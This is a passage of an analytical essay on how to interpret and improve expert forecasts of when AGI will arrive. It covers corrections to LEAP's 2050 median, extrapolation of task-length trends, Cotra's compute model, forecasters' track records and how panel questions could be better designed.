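The panel's own vote decides when a system has met the definition, though, so the date doesn't depend only on ability. Panellists will probably want to see the system at work in many occupations before they agree, so slow adoption could delay the recorded date. This is a reason to add some years, but not to multiply the wait by 1.6 or 2.3. Including the 20% chance panellists give to AGI not coming before 2100 already moves the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving to about 2057, without any correction for past errors.

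### Moving the date earlier

The recent AI forecasts are a closer comparison, since they concern the same technology and often come from the same people. Some causes of their errors are also known, and could affect long-range dates too. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low test scores. When ability grows exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

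The errors have continued even in very short-range forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. OpenAI published a solution in September.

However, most of these errors share a cause, as with the 2022 tournament's four tests, so they amount to perhaps one or two independent observations. The record is also too short to show whether any forecast dates will prove decades too early.

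Forecasters did much better on GDP and employment than on mathematics, so the choice of questions affects the correction as much for AI as it does across technologies. There is also a risk of correcting for the same errors twice. LEAP's members named 2050 after they had seen AI beat their forecasts for coding and mathematics tests, so they may already have allowed for those errors.

They can't have allowed for much, because their ratings of AI's future impact had barely risen and the Navier–Stokes proof was still to come. It also matters little that the errors share a cause if that cause is bringing AGI closer. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and argue that this agreement strengthens the evidence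 for those dates. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent, but the people behind them follow the same news and read one another's forecasts.

On balance, there is a good case for a date somewhat earlier than 2050, but no reliable way to estimate how much earlier. The multipliers from mathematics give 2028 or 2029, but it would be reckless to apply them to every office job, because nobody can check a manager's or a social worker's decisions the way a computer checks a proof.

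### Ability earlier, wide use later

Splitting the date fits the comparison between fields best, since panels were too late mainly on abilities and too early on adoption. One person's forecasts offer a small further test. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about the next five years of AI. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

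Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves before answering, and groups of AI agents that check each other's work. He was right that AI would not yet have raised GDP growth by 2026, but he expected new chip factories too early. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, but says the number is already in the billions. Wide use can therefore come sooner than expected when people need only a phone and an internet connection. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how slowly the physical world changes. Kokotajlo called this a myth, although he made that mistake with chip factories.

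Applied to 2050, the split gives dates that are implausibly far apart. The mildest of the AI multipliers puts the ability in 2031, and the multiplier for driverless cars puts wide use in 2065 or later. LEAP's definition combines what a system can do, what it costs and whether anyone sells it, so 2050 is a single date for all three and neither multiplier clearly applies.

The 69 years between AI Impacts' dates for all tasks and all jobs can't be used to measure the gap either. Sarma and colleagues say the later date requires economic deployment as well as ability, but respondents were told to ignore adoption.

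An organiser could solve the problem by asking about ability and use separately, for example when AI will be able to prepare a company's accounts as well as an accountant, and when half of companies will let it. Until a panel has answered such pairs of questions, the split between ability and use suggests only which way to adjust a date, not by how much. It still helps governments plan for dangerous abilities, which matter as soon as one group has them, and for unemployment, which depends on how many employers use AI.

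### Continuing a trend instead

In their review, Fye et al. found that numerical methods predicted timing better than experts did, which is a reason to extrapolate a measured trend instead of using the panel's date. The obvious candidate is METR's series on the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which had reached 3.1 hours by May 2026. The AI Futures Project has estimated how fast this length doubles and how long the tasks must become before AI can take over all the coding at an AI company.

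If L is the current task length, R the required length and d the doubling time, the wait is d × log₂(R/L). Kokotajlo earlier assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months and a required length of three years of work, or about 6,000 hours. Reaching that length takes 10.9 doublings, which gives a date in spring 2031. In 2026 he changed the assumptions to four months and one year of work, which takes 9.3 doublings and gives the middle of 2029. The faster doubling accounts for 16 of the 23 months between the two dates, and the lower requirement for about six.

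The speed comes from data, but the requirement is Kokotajlo's own judgement, and he lowered it because a new model impressed him. Coding is also only one occupation. To reach LEAP's definition, a forecaster would have to guess how ability at software carries over to law, teaching or management. Nobody has a comparable data series for those occupations.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used a model to estimate when it would become affordable to train an AI with human-level abilities. Her median was about 2050, the same as LEAP's. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy, but she ignored the possibility that companies would train each model for longer. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two or three years, but the article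 puts the actual efficiency gain at threefold every year. By 2022 she had moved her median to about 2040.

A supporter of trend forecasts can reply that a forecast ought to fail this way, because anyone can see which of Cotra's inputs was wrong, replace it and get a new date. Nobody can do that with LEAP's 2050, which is the median of several hundred private judgements. This is a strong argument for publishing a trend forecast beside a panel's date, but we can't yet tell which is closer because neither date has arrived.

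### Using the panel to see disagreement

Sarma and colleagues would use forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios, to prepare for events such as an invasion or a terrorist attack without first agreeing on how likely they are. On this view, a panel is most valuable for showing that informed people disagree and why. People with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that LEAP members with similar forecasts sometimes had deeply different reasons for them, so even agreement can mislead.

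The weakness of this approach is that somebody still has to decide when to act, and a range from 2030 to "never" lets every official pick the year that suits the existing budget. Disagreement within a panel also understates the uncertainty when nearly everyone is wrong in the same direction, as they were about the Mathematical Olympiad.

Planners can get around the first problem by attaching decisions to events instead of years. Sarma and colleagues suggest two such triggers: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI doing more than half of AI research. A government could decide now what it will do when either happens, and use trends to estimate how soon it must be ready. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, as the AI Futures Project estimates, AI would complete a three-week project of 120 hours 80% of the time in the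 first half of 2028. On that trend, a ministry that takes three years to pass a law should already have started, whether or not it accepts the 2050 date.

### Where a good record stops

Another possibility is to listen only to the people or programs that have been accurate so far. But Open Philanthropy points out that most questions in the project that identified the first superforecasters looked one to six months ahead. Tetlock's earlier study of experts measured accuracy up to about five years ahead and included few longer forecasts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* warns that nobody had tested superforecasters over periods as long as those in the 2022 tournament's long-range AI forecasts.

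Superforecasters' answers have changed a lot. In 2022 one group gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists. In 2026 LEAP's superforecasters gave roughly a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2047. The groups and tests differ, but a change of that size in four years suggests that a good short-range record does not make long-range forecasts stable.

A forecaster's record on one subject may also fail to carry over to another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people earned their reputations for AI forecasting when the main question was what the technology could do, which they could answer by extrapolating trends. Kokotajlo's technical forecasts of 2021 mostly held up, but his forecasts of a surge in AI propaganda and of an internet split between ideological groups mostly did not. *AI 2027* shows a similar pattern. It predicted that China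 would bring its AI companies together under central control by mid-2026, but they still compete. Nardo thinks that politics, trade and culture will increasingly determine how AI goes, so the old reputations are a weaker guide to accuracy.

This is plausible, but it rests largely on the work of one forecaster, whose political record is mixed. Kokotajlo foresaw American restrictions on selling chips to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. He also told Collier that he was unsure how much AI propaganda there had been. An older example that supports Nardo is the Japanese forecast for organ transplants, which failed for social reasons.

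AI forecasters have the same problem to a greater degree. In Wilson's series of contests, the best AI team trailed professional forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 in the summer of 2026. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives ForecastBench scores of 68.9 for a typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best AI systems. Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. Someone would score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't, which is a Brier score of about 0.10.

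These scores don't show that AI can predict when AGI will arrive. No modern AI forecaster has existed long enough for a ten-year forecast to come due, and testing one on old questions is difficult because its training data may include the outcomes. Alexander says researchers still need to learn how accuracy declines on more unusual kinds of question. AI forecasters, like everyone else, have so far underestimated how fast AI would progress.

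### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about AI, unlike a weather forecast, may affect what it predicts. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) warns that forecasts can sway decision-makers, markets and public opinion, and so make the predicted outcome more likely. An early date for AGI can attract investment in computing power, which brings AGI closer, but it can also alarm legislators into passing restrictions that delay it. Harford adds that forecasters may intend to influence the outcome, and cites the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who says the sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is "to make them be there".

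Past errors are a limited guide because a forecast can change when a technology arrives. Suppose a panel warns that AGI will arrive in 2035, governments slow development down, and it arrives in 2045. The panel's date would be ten years off, even though AGI might have arrived in 2035 without the slowdown. If so, adding ten years to the next panel's date would be a mistake unless governments were going to react the same way again.

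LEAP's date of 2050 probably has little influence, because investors hear much earlier dates from the heads of AI companies. But LEAP's members must guess how governments will react to those earlier dates.

Organisers can deal with part of this by asking for conditional forecasts, such as the date of AGI if governments restrict development and the date if they don't. Sarma and colleagues recommend such questions because officials can't learn from a single probability whether their own decisions would change it. De Neufville, a professional forecaster, makes a similar complaint.

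Answers to conditional questions can be mistaken for claims about cause, as Alexander explains with an example about elections and the economy. Panellists might give an earlier date for a world where governments restrict AI because they think governments would do so only if AI were advancing alarmingly fast. A careless reader would conclude that restrictions speed AI up. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying whether AI forecasters can tell what a decision would indicate from what it would cause. It uses *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it made.

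### What to ask a panel

Many of these difficulties come from the questions, which organisers can improve at little cost. The hardest part is choosing the criterion. Test scores are easy to check, but Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests often become too easy within two years of release. Definitions based on jobs stay relevant, but nobody can check every occupation, which is why LEAP will settle its AGI question by a vote. An organiser could instead name 20 occupations in advance, collect real tasks from each, and have clients compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. That would be expensive, but somebody could later check whether the panel's date was right.

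Respondents also need a way to answer "never", and the organiser needs to keep those answers in the published result. It helps to ask for the probability by several fixed years. LEAP's published figures, multiplied through by the 80% chance that AGI comes before 2100, give roughly this:

| AGI by | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 | 2100 | Not before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert's probability | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

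Readers of this row would not take 2050 as the year in which experts expect AGI. AI researchers' answers implied much later dates when they were asked for probabilities than when they were asked for years, so a careful organiser would ask a random half of the panel for probabilities and the other half for years, and publish both results.

Respondents should declare their employer, their research grants and any shares they hold in AI companies. LEAP's company staff answered much like its economists, so these interests may well make no difference to the average, but readers can't know that unless the organiser collects the declarations. Sarma and colleagues would go further and keep forecasting institutions independent of the organisations whose future they predict.

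Finally, organisers should repeat the same question, with the same wording and as far as possible the same people. The forecasting site Metaculus has asked one question about AGI for years, and nearly 2,000 people have answered it. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median forecast was 50 years away in 2020, and that it moved from 2031 to 2033 in the year to February 2026. The expected wait therefore grew from about six years to about seven during a year of rapid progress, which a one-off survey would have missed. But 80,000 Hours also criticises the question's definition of AGI, and Metaculus can't improve it now without breaking the series, so organisers need to get the wording right before the first survey.
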